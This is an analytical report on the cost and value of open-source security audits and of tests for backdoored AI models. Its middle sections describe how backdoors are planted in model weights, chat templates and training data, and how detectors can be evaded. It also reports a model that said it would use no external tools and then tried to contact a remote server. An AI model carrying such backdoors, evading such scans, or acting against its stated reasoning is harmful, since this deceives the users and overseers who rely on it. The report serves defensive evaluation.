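The clearest cost figures come from audits that OSTIF arranged for the Sovereign Tech Agency, a German public body that funds open-source infrastructure. According to OSTIF's *2024 Sovereign Tech Agency Security Audit Impact Report* (2025), $472,000 paid for 1,865 hours of expert work on seven projects, including curl and Node.js. The average project received about 266 hours and cost $67,000, or $253 per hour. The 100 hours available to the funder in the earlier examples would cover less than half of an average audit.

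The audits led to 50 fixed security issues, at a cost of $9,440 each. OSTIF puts the cost at $3,000 per result because it also counts more than 100 security tools that the auditors built or improved. Auditors can lower that figure by writing more tests, whether or not the tests find anything, though a good fuzz test may well be worth as much as a fix.

OSTIF compares the $3,000 with $4.88 million, IBM's estimate of the average cost of a data breach. Most flaws never lead to a breach, so the comparison makes audits look more cost-effective than the figures justify. At $9,440 per fix, an audit would pay for itself if each fixed flaw had about a 1 in 500 chance of causing a breach of average cost. That seems plausible for a critical flaw in curl, but much less so for a minor one in a little-used tool.

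A later report by OSTIF covers nine engagements for the same agency in 2024 and 2025, some of which also appear in the earlier report. The nine engagements cost $642,000, or about $71,000 each, and produced 66 findings. Six were critical or high, 21 were medium, and 39 were low or informational. Maintainers fixed all 27 findings rated medium or above and 95% of the rest.

The total cost works out to $107,000 for each of the six most serious findings. Three of the six were in conda-forge, which distributes software to many scientists, and the other three came from three separate engagements. The remaining five engagements found nothing critical or high. A funder who paid for only one or two audits could easily get no serious findings.

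The $107,000 paid for more than finding flaws. In LLVM, a set of tools for building compilers, the auditors got fuzzing on OSS-Fuzz working again and increased the code it reached from 1.1 million to 2.4 million lines. They also fixed 11 security issues that OSS-Fuzz had already reported. Eight of these apparently count among the 21 medium findings, since the other engagements list only 13. In the data-processing library Jackson, auditors found 19 issues and submitted patches for 14 of them. Supplying fixes saves volunteers work and makes a timely fix more likely.

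OSTIF's annual totals are a poor basis for estimating cost per audit. OSTIF's *2024*, a review of that year, gives $1.85 million and 60 audits, which would be about $31,000 each, but the 60 include unfinished audits and the 25 short AI reviews. OSTIF's *2025 Annual Report* gives $2.8 million and 24 published audits, or $117,000 each. However, 49 projects benefited from direct review that year, so some of the money probably went to work that OSTIF had not yet published. Dividing by 49 gives $57,000. The Sovereign Tech Agency's average of around $70,000 is a better guide for planning.

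The 24 audits published in 2025 produced 231 findings, of which 16 were critical or high, 34 were medium and 181 were low or informational. Maintainers fixed all the findings rated medium or above and 80% of the rest, or about 84% overall. OSTIF claimed more than 98% when it announced the results. The discrepancy concerns only low and informational findings, so it matters little for judging how well the audits reduced serious risk.

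These impressive fix rates probably would not hold for every project. OSTIF considers maintainers' participation essential to a successful audit, so it has good reason to avoid projects where nobody will take part, such as the two inactive ones among the 25.

### Audits as a condition of promotion

The CNCF pays for audits partly because its projects need them to reach "graduated" status, its highest maturity level. OSTIF's *CNCF Managed Audit Program Report 2025* records more than $500,000 of spending and 112 findings, 13 of them critical or high. The eight audits it describes account for only 72 of the 112 findings, so the total presumably includes audits still under way. We therefore can't tell what each audit or serious finding cost.

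Since 2021 the CNCF's audits have found 131 critical or high flaws. OSTIF's *2024 Independent Security Audit Impact Report* (2024) lists 28 findings of medium severity or worse for that year, so on these figures at least 90 of the 131 date from before 2024. Possible explanations are that the CNCF started with its weakest projects, that the projects improved, or that auditors became stricter about what they rate "high". The first two suggest that further audits will find less, which matters to a funder deciding whether to continue the programme.

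### Nine weeks on one AI tool

Alpha-Omega, which funded the 25 short reviews, also supported a deep audit of ExecuTorch, a tool that runs PyTorch models on phones and other small devices. Cygan, Vandevanter and Dahlgren, from the security firm Trail of Bits, spent nine engineer-weeks on the audit in January and February 2026. Their report, *PyTorch ExecuTorch Security Assessment* (2026), lists 42 findings, eight of them high severity.

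Many of the flaws were in how ExecuTorch reads a model file. The file records where each piece of data begins and how long it is, and ExecuTorch adds the two numbers to check that the data ends within the allowed space. Computers store whole numbers in a fixed amount of memory, so a sum that is too large wraps around to a small one. If the largest possible number were 255, for example, 250 + 10 would come out as 4 and pass a check against a limit of 100. ExecuTorch could then write outside its own memory, which might let whoever made the file run code on the device.

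Ready-made scanners found almost none of this. Semgrep found nothing with either public rules or Trail of Bits' private ones. Cppcheck found nothing relevant to security in ExecuTorch's own code, and CodeQL found one issue. The compiler flagged hundreds of risky number conversions, but someone still had to work out which ones mattered.

The auditors then wrote five Semgrep rules for the mistakes they had seen and used them to find 26 more instances. They also wrote a "relatively simple" fuzz test. Fuzzing found 23 of the 42 flaws, even though the project already had some fuzzing. A funder who had relied on the ready-made scanners would have thought ExecuTorch had almost no flaws. Learning the code first made the automated tools far more useful, as in the earlier model where preparation speeds up the search.

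Cygan and colleagues are "convinced" that more high-severity flaws remain after their nine-week review. They did not cover the integration with Android and iOS or review in depth the code for several makers' chips, including Qualcomm's and Samsung's. As a precaution that required no patch, they advised developers not to load models from untrusted sources until the checks had improved significantly.

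Assuming a 40-hour week, the ExecuTorch audit produced one finding for every 8.6 hours of work. The short reviews produced one AI-specific vulnerability for every 10 hours of manual review, and the first seven Sovereign Tech Agency audits led to one fix for every 37 hours. The nine-week ExecuTorch audit was no less productive per hour than a four-hour review, despite the diminishing returns expected of a longer audit, because the code had so many similar mistakes that the auditors had not run out of them. A comparable effort on a mature library might find very little. On this evidence, the choice of project should concern a funder at least as much as the length of the audit.

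### Paying maintainers to do the work

GitHub launched its Secure Open Source Fund in November 2024. Each project receives $10,000, and its maintainers take a three-week course in skills such as threat modelling (working out who might attack a project and how). GitHub's *Securing the supply chain at scale* puts the payment at about $500 per hour, which implies 20 hours of work. According to GitHub's *What 50 open source projects taught us about security*, maintainers get $6,000 during the course and $2,000 at each of two security check-ins, after six and twelve months. The later payments give them a reason to continue the work after the course ends.

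Three AI projects from Ada Logics' list have taken part. Ollama's developers examined how they distribute and run models and removed unneeded dependencies. AutoGPT's developers added static analysis to every proposed change, overhauled their security policy and drew up 28 further tasks. The third, LangChain, joined the fourth session in 2026. GitHub also invited OpenClaw, an AI agent, to that session because it was the site's fastest-growing project. OpenClaw's maintainers wrote a plan for responding to security incidents and audited the automated workflows that build and test their code.

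By the end of its third session, the fund had paid $1.38 million to 138 projects, according to GitHub's *Securing the AI software supply chain*. At least one project, Node.js, appears twice in the lists of participants. GitHub credits the programme with 191 new CVEs and more than 600 resolved leaks of secrets, such as passwords and access keys. The fourth session added 50 projects and more than $500,000.

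These results are not comparable with an audit's findings. In the first two sessions, maintainers fixed more than 1,100 vulnerabilities detected by CodeQL, GitHub's own scanner, but GitHub does not say how many an attacker could have used. Some of the new CVEs may exist because maintainers have started to publish flaws they would once have fixed quietly. GitHub also reports that 99% of third-session projects finished with its core security features switched on, but this is a better measure of the use of GitHub's products than of how many flaws remain.

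The fund is most promising as a complement to audits. OSTIF arranged the first audit of nvm, a tool that manages versions of Node.js, in 2024. nvm's maintainer later joined the fund, wrote the project's first incident-response plan and drew on lessons from the audit. It might make sense for an AI project with no security policy to join the fund first and be audited afterwards, so that somebody is ready to deal with the auditors' reports.

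### The programmes side by side

| Programme | Projects | Effort or cost | Findings | Fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada Logics short reviews | 25 AI projects | 100 hours of manual code review | 10 AI-specific vulnerabilities | Reported privately, no fix rate |
| Fuzzing added by Ada Logics | 1 of the 25 | Runs continuously, setup time not published | Nearly 50 bugs, at least 10 relevant to security | No fix rate |
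| Sovereign Tech Agency, 2024 | 7 | $472,000; 1,865 hours | 50 (fixed issues only) | 50 |
| Sovereign Tech Agency, 2024–2025 | 9 engagements | $642,000 | 6 critical or high, 21 medium, 39 lower | 100%, 100%, 95% |
| CNCF, 2025 | 8 published audits, 13 including work in progress | Over $500,000 | 13 critical or high, 25 medium, 74 lower | 100%, 100%, 95% |
| All OSTIF audits, 2025 | 24 published audits, 49 projects helped | $2.8 million | 16 critical or high, 34 medium, 181 lower | 100%, 100%, 80% |
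| ExecuTorch, 2026 | 1 AI tool | 9 engineer-weeks | 8 high, 14 medium, 19 low, 1 undetermined | Auditors reviewed the fixes |
| GitHub fund, first three sessions | 138 | $1.38 million | 191 CVEs | Over 600 leaked secrets resolved |

Several rows overlap, so adding them up would count some audits twice. The programmes also keep choosing the same projects. The 2024 report covers seven projects that OSTIF audited for the Sovereign Tech Agency, and six of them (curl, Node.js, Express, Fastify, LLVM and nvm) have also taken part in GitHub's fund. Each choice is defensible because these projects are important, but a funder choosing the next project should check who has already paid for work on it.

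This overlap also makes the programmes hard to evaluate. If Node.js has fewer serious flaws in two years, the audit, the fund or the maintainers' own work could be responsible. None of the programmes assigned projects at random. Ada Logics picked popular ones, the CNCF audits projects that want promotion, and GitHub mostly takes applicants, who presumably care more about security than maintainers who never apply.

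A funder with 40 suitable candidates and money to audit 20 could choose the 20 by lot, then compare the vulnerabilities later found in the audited and unaudited projects. Both groups would need equal scrutiny afterwards, or the audited projects might look worse only because more people had examined them. OSTIF has called for research on the long-term impact of audits.

Counts also depend on how auditors group their findings. Cygan and colleagues treated hundreds of compiler warnings as one finding and did not individually add the 26 extra instances from their Semgrep rules to the total of 42. Another firm might have reported more than 60. By contrast, OSTIF's totals of findings "with security impact" include informational ones, such as two about the configuration of curl's code. Severity labels are somewhat more useful than totals, but firms apply them differently, so one firm's "high" may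 be another's "medium".

### What a clean report is worth

The Sovereign Tech Agency's audit of curl's code for HTTP/3, a newer version of the web's main protocol, found only those two informational issues. An audit of nghttp3 and ngtcp2, two related libraries, found three. These low counts may mean that the code is very good or that the auditors looked in the wrong places, and the counts alone are not enough to tell which.

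A short review that finds nothing should reassure a funder very little. Under the earlier model's original detection curve, four hours without a finding lowered the chance of a serious flaw only from 50% to about 45%, while 50 hours lowered it to about 8%.

Auditors rarely know what share of a project's flaws they found, but they can report what they covered. In GNU libmicrohttpd2, a small web server library, the auditors' fuzzers reached 35% of the code, and Cygan and colleagues list the parts of ExecuTorch that their audit did not cover. A funder could estimate the share that reviewers find by testing them on an old version of a project with several flaws that its maintainers have since fixed. The reviewers would have to work without looking up the fixes, which is hard to enforce.

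Later discoveries are another check on past reviews, though an imperfect one. Underhill (2026), in *DEF CON 34*, reports that researchers found 10 vulnerabilities in llama.cpp, one of the 25 projects that Ada Logics had reviewed more than a year earlier. A four-hour review could easily have missed them, but developers may also have added some of the flawed code after the 2024 review.

### How long an audit stays useful

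An audit applies to one version of a project. Trail of Bits finished its review of ExecuTorch in February 2026 and delivered the final report, including its check of the fixes, on 25 June. The developers could have introduced new flaws during those four months. If developers rewrite 30% of a project's code each year, 70% of the audited code will remain after one year and 34% after three. Even unchanged code can become unsafe if new code uses it in unexpected ways.

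One solution is to audit only what has changed. In spring 2023 Ada Logics audited Notary, a CNCF project for signing software and checking signatures, and the maintainers fixed all seven findings by July. A year later the CNCF ordered a second audit from Quarkslab, covering features added since the first. In 2025 OSTIF published what appear to be the results of this second audit, which include one medium-severity finding, one low-severity finding and nine informational findings.

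OSTIF says that projects with follow-up audits tend to have less severe flaws the second time. That may be true, but Notary is weak evidence for it, because a different firm did the second audit and examined different code. Projects that ask for a second audit may also be better run than those that do not.

Attack methods change too, so an audit can become outdated even if the code stays the same. Under bestpractices.dev's *FLOSS Best Practices Criteria (Gold Badge)*, an open-source project must have had a security review within the last five years to earn the gold badge. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* argues that a three-year-old audit is now "almost worthless" in most cases, even for unchanged code, because AI has made finding and exploiting flaws so much cheaper.

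zkSecurity sells both audits and an AI auditing tool, so it benefits if customers believe this. It does give one striking example. In 2026 attackers exploited a live cryptographic system whose developers had not completed its setup correctly, and friendly hackers used the same mistake in another system to rescue about $1.5 million. Audits usually leave this setup out, according to zkSecurity, although a simple prompt to an AI model reveals the mistake immediately.

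A three-year-old audit still has some value, because the flaws that auditors found and maintainers fixed are still fixed. But it no longer provides much reassurance about the flaws it missed. In 2023, a clean result meant that a skilled person had searched for weeks without success, and few attackers would have spent longer. An attacker can now search more thoroughly for much less money. AWS reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.6 alone found more than 500 high-severity flaws in open-source software. Five years between reviews is therefore probably too long for an important library, even if its code hasn't changed.

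The tools that auditors leave behind can stay useful longer than their findings. ExecuTorch's developers can run the five Semgrep rules and the fuzz test on every new version. But LLVM's fuzzing had stopped working before auditors repaired it, so someone has to maintain these tools and read their results. For an AI tool that changes every week, a funder could also reserve some of the auditors' hours for reviewing the next major version before its release.

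## Tests of model files and weights

ExecuTorch's auditors could identify a faulty addition in its code and write a rule to find similar mistakes. Nobody can review a model's weights this way, because no single weight means anything by itself. Users also have no reason to suspect a model with a backdoor until someone enters the trigger.

*BadEngram* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) measured how normal a backdoored model can look. The team, from Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe, made two backdoored versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next by changing 0.019% of its parameters. Given the trigger, one version complied with 47.8% of the harmful requests in a standard test, and the other with 64.0% in a second test. Without the trigger, the rates were 0.9% and zero, no higher than for the original model. The second version also answered 84 of 100 factual questions correctly, compared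 with 87 for the original. A company that ran only ordinary tests would probably have accepted the second version, and an outsider who knew the trigger could then have bypassed its safeguards.

ProjectDiscovery's altered Qwen model, which leaked credentials through a coding agent, poses the same problem. The company's researchers wrote that "almost nothing you run today would notice" such a backdoor, according to Help Net Security. Some checks might still detect it, and the quickest take seconds.

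### Signatures and provenance

The easiest check is to confirm that a file is the one its developer published. The developer signs the file with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to detect later changes. Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to do this before they test a model's behaviour. Help Net Security quotes the reason from their guidance: "No volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." If a model has no signature, Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend recording its integrity as an open risk.

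This check would catch anyone who passed off ProjectDiscovery's model as Alibaba's original. Fogel and colleagues tried a similar check against their own attack. Their program compared the model's files with a list signed by the publisher, accepting the original Qwen model and rejecting the altered one. The comparison has to cover the whole model because the attack left more than 99.9% of the parameters unchanged.

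A valid signature doesn't show that a model was safe when the developer signed it. If an attacker had poisoned the training data, or the developer had planted a backdoor, the file would still pass the signature check. Signatures are also little help with the compressed copies that volunteers publish, since compression changes the file. A reviewer could repeat the compression on the signed original and compare the results, but only if the volunteer has published the settings.

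Attackers can spread malware by impersonating a model's publisher, without altering the model itself. In May 2026 a Hugging Face repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter copied the description of a new OpenAI model almost word for word, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026). It included instructions to run a script, which on Windows installed software that stole data from browsers and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository topped the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads in 18 hours, although the attackers may have inflated the number. Inspecting the weights would not have revealed the script, but users could have detected the fraud by checking the publisher's name.

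### Scans for executable content

The next easiest check is to scan a model's files for code that could run when a program loads them, since Pickle files can contain such code. Hugging Face shows results from several companies' scanners beside each file, and it added VirusTotal's results in October 2025 (VirusTotal, 2025).

Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* gives the largest count of flagged models, 51,700 by April 2025, or about 3.7% of the repositories the company had examined. In an earlier scan, Protect AI found 3,354 models that could run code, and Hugging Face's own scans had not marked 1,347 of them as unsafe. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes a 2024 scan in which the security company JFrog flagged around 100 models. About a fifth of those could open a connection that gave an attacker remote access to the user's device.

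| Scan | Examined | Flagged | Confirmed malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, earlier scan | Over 400,000 models | 3,354 models | No figure |
| JFrog, 2024 | No figure | About 100 models | No figure |
| Protect AI, to April 2025 | 4.47 million versions in 1.41 million repositories | 51,700 models, 352,000 issues | No figure |

The missing figures in the last column matter most. Protect AI flags any model that can run arbitrary code, whatever the code is for, because attackers can make harmful code look innocent. Security researchers may have uploaded some of the models that JFrog flagged. Checking the 352,000 issues that Protect AI flagged, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 29 years of full-time work.

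JFrog, which sells security software, claims that its method eliminates 96% of the false positives from scanners on Hugging Face. Even if the claim is right, it doesn't show how many dangerous files the method misses. Help Net Security reports that researchers at the security company F5 warn against treating a repository's scans as a guarantee of safety. A company can avoid much of the problem by accepting only formats that cannot run code, such as safetensors.

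A model may also come with a chat template, a short program that arranges messages in the form the model expects. An attacker can hide instructions in the template without changing the weights. Pillar Security's *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation* covers such backdoors in 18 models. Unlike weights, a template is text that a reviewer can read. Hugging Face had more than 180,000 compressed models in January 2026, but only about 2,600 included distinct templates. A program could compare those with the developers' originals so that people would need to read only the differences.

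### Automated prompt tests

Automated prompt tests send a model prepared inputs and score its answers. They reveal how the model behaves, which file scans cannot do. Mozilla's *0DIN is open-sourcing AI security and the hard-earned knowledge behind it* announces a free scanner with 179 tests in 35 families. These tests mostly use known tricks for making a model break its rules or reveal data, so they will find a backdoor only if one of them happens to contain the trigger.

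Guessing the trigger is rarely practical. The model used most in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens, which allows about 2.4 billion two-token phrases, and a trigger can be longer than two tokens.

*An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested two ways to search for backdoor triggers without guessing. One fed a model's answers back to it as new inputs, and the other repeated the same prompt. Across six fine-tuned open-weight models, feeding answers back found triggers in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% for repeating the prompt. On clean models, feeding answers back raised 2 false alarms in 1,185 rounds, and repeating the prompt raised none in 1,200.

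A reviewer would run many rounds on each model. If rounds were independent, 100 rounds of the first method would find a trigger in 89% of backdoored models, but would also raise a false alarm on 16% of clean ones. Real results would vary more between models, because both false alarms came from Llama-3.2 and repeating the prompt never found anything in Qwen-3.

Tests can also reveal suspicious behaviour whose cause is unclear. In October 2026 Cohere, a Canadian AI company and competitor of Alibaba, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next had tried to send a short test string to a server in Beijing. The model had written in its reasoning that it would use no external tools, according to The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server*. Other researchers suspected that the model was repeating a habit from training, where it may have practised storing files on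 Alibaba's servers. Cohere could not tell whether anyone had intended the behaviour.

It was also very rare. IBTimes UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* gives a rate of fewer than one in 100,000 actions, so a test of 1,000 actions would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it. Yet Cohere calculated that there could be up to 100 attempts a week on a service handling 10 million actions in that time. A company with private data has reason to block the model's internet access whether an attacker or an accident causes the attempts.

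### Searches for triggers

A trigger search is an attempt to recover the secret phrase from the model itself. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that Microsoft built for this. The scanner relies on the tendency of backdoored models to memorize the examples an attacker trained them on.

The scanner first has the model produce text under 510 different settings and collects fragments that recur. It then adds each fragment to ordinary prompts and looks for three signs of a trigger: the model's attention to the fragment is low while it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answers differ from its usual ones. Finally, it checks whether any of the ten most suspicious fragments makes the model misbehave. The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger. In the smallest model, a single token from the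 trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence when triggered, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. In the team's own comparison, it did better than two earlier detectors, BAIT and ICLScan. On Llama-3.1-8B models that repeated a fixed sentence, it found 83% of the backdoors, compared with 77% for BAIT and 42% for ICLScan. BAIT did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models, and ICLScan required prior knowledge of what the backdoor did.

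The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is too few to show that its false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flagged 5% of clean models would have about an even chance of flagging none of the 13. It would take about 300 clean models without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%.

The team had planted most of the backdoors itself, and all of them used fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tried the scanner's starting point on a backdoor that responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model produced related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it.

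The scanner's last step also depends on what the reviewer measures. To find backdoors that produce insecure code, Bullwinkel and colleagues counted vulnerabilities in the model's answers. Finding a backdoor that leaks passwords would probably require a different measure. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as one part of a wider defence.

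TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that began in 2020, also found that trigger search was the most successful approach, though it takes a lot of computation. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls traditional detection methods "obsolete" for large language models. Given Microsoft's results, that seems too pessimistic for triggers that are fixed phrases, but it is a fairer judgement on triggers that depend on a topic or the course of a conversation.

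Searches without a known target are also prone to false alarms. TrojAI's researchers found "natural" trojans, faulty shortcuts that a model learns by itself, such as always associating cows with grass. An attacker may be able to exploit one just like a planted trigger. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* adds that models are full of harmless triggers, such as the phrase "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. The post concludes that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing the attacker's aim. The fixed-sentence results contradict the strongest form of that conclusion, but the warning about false alarms still holds.

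### Reading the weights without running the model

Some detectors analyse the weights without running the suspect model. Khilar compared a suspect model with its public base model and a few ordinary retrained versions of that base, to find tokens that the suspect's retraining had affected unusually strongly. In tests on two small models, the method's top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

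Differences in training settings can look like tampering. They caused the first version of the method to wrongly flag 2 of 6 clean models, and adjusting for the overall size of the changes removed both false alarms. But when Khilar trained eight models to evade the method, it identified none of the triggers, even though every backdoor still worked.

Khilar makes no claim about models much larger than a billion parameters, and weight analysis appears to work less well as models grow. In related work that Khilar summarizes, one kind of weight analysis separated poisoned from clean additions to models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters, but at 7 billion it scored 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Reese and colleagues likewise found that weight analysis worked much better on small models than on large ones. Weight analysis is therefore a low-effort first test for a small retrained model,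 but provides weak evidence about a large new one.

### Training data and internal activity

Examining the training data could reveal a backdoor at its source, but the poisoned part may be tiny. In 2025, Souly and colleagues found that a few hundred poisoned documents can plant a backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that the number needed stays nearly constant even for large models. An enormous dataset therefore protects a developer less than it would if attackers had to poison a fixed share of the data. A reviewer might have to find 250 documents in a collection of a billion, or one in four million.

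Poisoning an existing model by retraining it may take even fewer examples. Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, used ten examples to make a model reliably write code that attackers could exploit. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, according to Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI*.

A developer who planted a backdoor could leave the documents that reveal it out of any training data it published. If the published data is complete, it is most useful after a trigger search has suggested a phrase, because a reviewer can then search the data for that phrase.

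A model's internal activity can also help to confirm a suspicion. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria studied models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. They used sparse autoencoders to break the models' activity into simpler features. This let them separate triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but they already knew the triggers. Suppressing some of the features stopped the model from switching languages, while other features responded to the trigger without controlling the model's behavior.

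That result doesn't show that backdoors can be reliably removed. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem, because traces may remain after an attempt. For most users, the safest response to a confirmed backdoor is to stop using the model.

### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors may be impossible to detect in practice. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that someone who constructs a model's weights can plant a backdoor that no test can find in a practical amount of time, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, and it covers only simple two-layer networks, far smaller than a language model.

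Later work summarized by Khilar extends the result to some image-recognition models. Another group showed that, for one class of networks, even unlimited computing power would not help the tester.

These proofs assume an attacker who can set the weights directly. An attacker who only poisons training data needs the model to learn the trigger from examples. Kaneko, whose work Khilar also discusses, argues that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any trigger a model can learn this way. If that is right, tests are more likely to work against outsiders who poison data than against a dishonest developer. A clean result can make a developer's honesty more credible, but users still have to trust the developer.

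### Screening 10,000 models

Suppose a funder scans 10,000 models, 10 of which have backdoors. The scan catches 60% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It therefore flags 6 backdoored models and about 100 clean ones, and misses 4 backdoored models. Before the scan, each model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a backdoor. Afterwards, the chance is about 1 in 18 for a flagged model and 1 in 2,500 for an unflagged one.

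Suppose a deep review costs $70,000, about the average for the Sovereign Tech Agency's code audits, and finds 80% of the backdoors present. Reviewing all 106 flagged models would cost $7.4 million and find about 4.8 backdoors, or one per $1.5 million. That is worthwhile if each discovery prevents more than $1.5 million of harm on average. Without the scan, deep reviews would cost $87.5 million per backdoor found. The scan itself would add only $100,000, at $10 per model.

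These figures include only the harm that finding a backdoor can still prevent. If a model is already public and only 10% of its users would replace their copies, the potential harm from the backdoor would have to be about $15 million to justify the same spending.

The rate of false alarms has a large effect on the cost:

| Backdoors caught by scan | Clean models flagged | Total flagged | Chance that a flagged model is bad | Review cost per backdoor found |
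|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1% | 16 | 38% | $0.2 million |
| 60% | 1% | 106 | 5.7% | $1.5 million |
| 60% | 5% | 506 | 1.2% | $7.4 million |
| 88% | 1% | 109 | 8.1% | $1.1 million |

Raising the detection rate to 88%, close to Microsoft's result for fixed sentences, lowers the cost by less than a third. Reducing the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% lowers it by 85%. But finding no false alarms in 13 clean models is compatible with all three false-alarm rates in the table, so a funder planning a budget should first test the scanner on several hundred clean models.

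The funder may not need a deep review to confirm every flag. If a scanner returns a suspected trigger, a reviewer can enter it and see what the model does. If the scanner only labels the model "suspicious", the reviewer has to search for a trigger.

A second scan could also shorten the list. If it had the same error rates and were independent of the first, about 5 of the 106 flagged models would remain, including 3.6 of the 6 with backdoors. The other 2.4 would wrongly appear safe. Two scans are unlikely to be independent, since a harmless shortcut that triggers a false alarm in one may do the same in the other. The second scan is better used for deciding which flagged models to review first than for clearing any of them.

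### When an unflagged model deserves a deep review

In this example, a flagged model is about 140 times as likely to have a backdoor as an unflagged one. Downloads vary by a much larger factor, from almost none for most models to hundreds of millions for a few.

Multiplying a model's users by its chance of a backdoor gives 57 for a flagged model with 1,000 users and about 400 for an unflagged one with a million. If harm is proportional to the number of users, the unflagged model should get the deep review first, even though the review will almost certainly find nothing.

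The cutoff of 140 assumes that deep reviews work equally well on flagged and unflagged models. They probably work less well on backdoors that a scan has missed. If they found 40% of those instead of 80%, an unflagged model would need 280 times the reach of a flagged one to rank above it. Either way, the funder should rank all 10,000 models in one list by chance of a backdoor, reach and likely success of the review, instead of reviewing every flagged model first.

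A clean scan is also weaker evidence that a model is safe if attackers can use the same scanner. They could keep altering a model until it passed, much as Khilar trained models to evade a test. Attackers have the most reason to do this for models with many users, so the scan's true detection rate may be lowest for those models.

Once the review of an unreleased model is complete, the developer should sign the exact files that the reviewers examined. Otherwise users can't tell whether the copy they download is the one that passed.

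## Cases in which one flaw reached many projects

Developers copy code from one another, build on the same libraries and retrain the same few base models, so one flaw can reach many projects. The Atlantic Council notes this of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL. The earlier screening example left out these links, since each of its 10,000 models had a separate chance of a backdoor. A funder who ignores them may rank the wrong projects first and count one flaw several times.

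### ShadowMQ

Large models often run on several processors or machines, so the parts of an inference server must exchange messages. Many servers use a library called ZeroMQ for this. Its Python version has a convenient function, recv_pyobj(), that receives a message and unpacks it with Pickle, which can run code contained in the message. If a server accepts such messages from anyone on the network, an attacker can send one that takes over the machine.

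In 2024 researchers at Oligo Security, which sells software for detecting attacks on running programs, found this flaw in Llama Stack, Meta's toolkit for building applications. They then found the same unsafe pattern in five other projects and named it ShadowMQ. The Hacker News (2025) covered their report in November.

| Project | Response by November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | Replaced Pickle with JSON, October 2024 |
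| vLLM | Relied on a newer engine without the flaw, May 2025 |
| NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM | Added a check on who sent each message, May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | Replaced Pickle with msgpack, June 2025 |
| SGLang | Incomplete fixes |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research project | No fix |

Oligo attributes the flaw's spread to copying between projects. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with the comment "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular's developers borrowed from both vLLM and SGLang. The evidence of copying is weaker for the other projects. Oligo found the flaw at Meta first, but that doesn't show vLLM or NVIDIA copied it from there. Some teams may have independently chosen the same convenient function, since its documentation gave little warning of the danger.

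The fixes differ in strength. JSON and msgpack hold only data, so switching to them removes the danger. NVIDIA's check rejects senders who lack a secret key, but it might not stop an attacker who had stolen the key. Oligo describes the vLLM flaw as fixed, but the National Vulnerability Database entry *CVE-2025-30165 Detail* records that the maintainers decided not to repair the old engine. The repair would have been "fairly invasive", and the engine had been off by default since version 0.8.0. OSV now lists 0.10.0 as the first version without the flaw.

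In March 2026 CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates vulnerability reports, published two more flaws of this kind in SGLang. Version 0.5.10 fixed both. In May, CERT/CC's *SGLang contains two remote code execution and one path traversal vulnerability* (2026) reported another. At that point, 19 months after Meta had fixed its version of the mistake, there was no patch and SGLang's maintainers had not responded.

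Unlike a flaw in a shared library, a flaw in copied code has to be fixed separately in each project. A list of dependencies wouldn't reveal the copies, because SGLang contained vLLM's code without depending on vLLM. But once someone has found the mistake, a reviewer can find the copies in a few minutes by searching other projects for the function's name.

### A library behind many AI tools

LiteLLM is a library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface, so it often holds the access keys for all of them. Integrity360, a security company, reports that LiteLLM has more than 95 million downloads a month and lists CrewAI, DSPy, Opik, Browser-Use, MLflow and OpenHands among the AI tools that depend on it. People who install one of these tools may never have heard of LiteLLM.

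On 24 March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the main site for Python packages, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). Underhill (2026) reports in *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack Exposes Credentials Across AI Ecosystems* that the packages quietly stole credentials and other sensitive data. PyPI later quarantined the project. Datadog's researchers link the attack to a campaign that began five days earlier with Trivy, a tool that scans software for vulnerabilities.

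The download figure doesn't show how many people the attack harmed. For instance, a tool that required an older version of LiteLLM would not have fetched the malicious versions.

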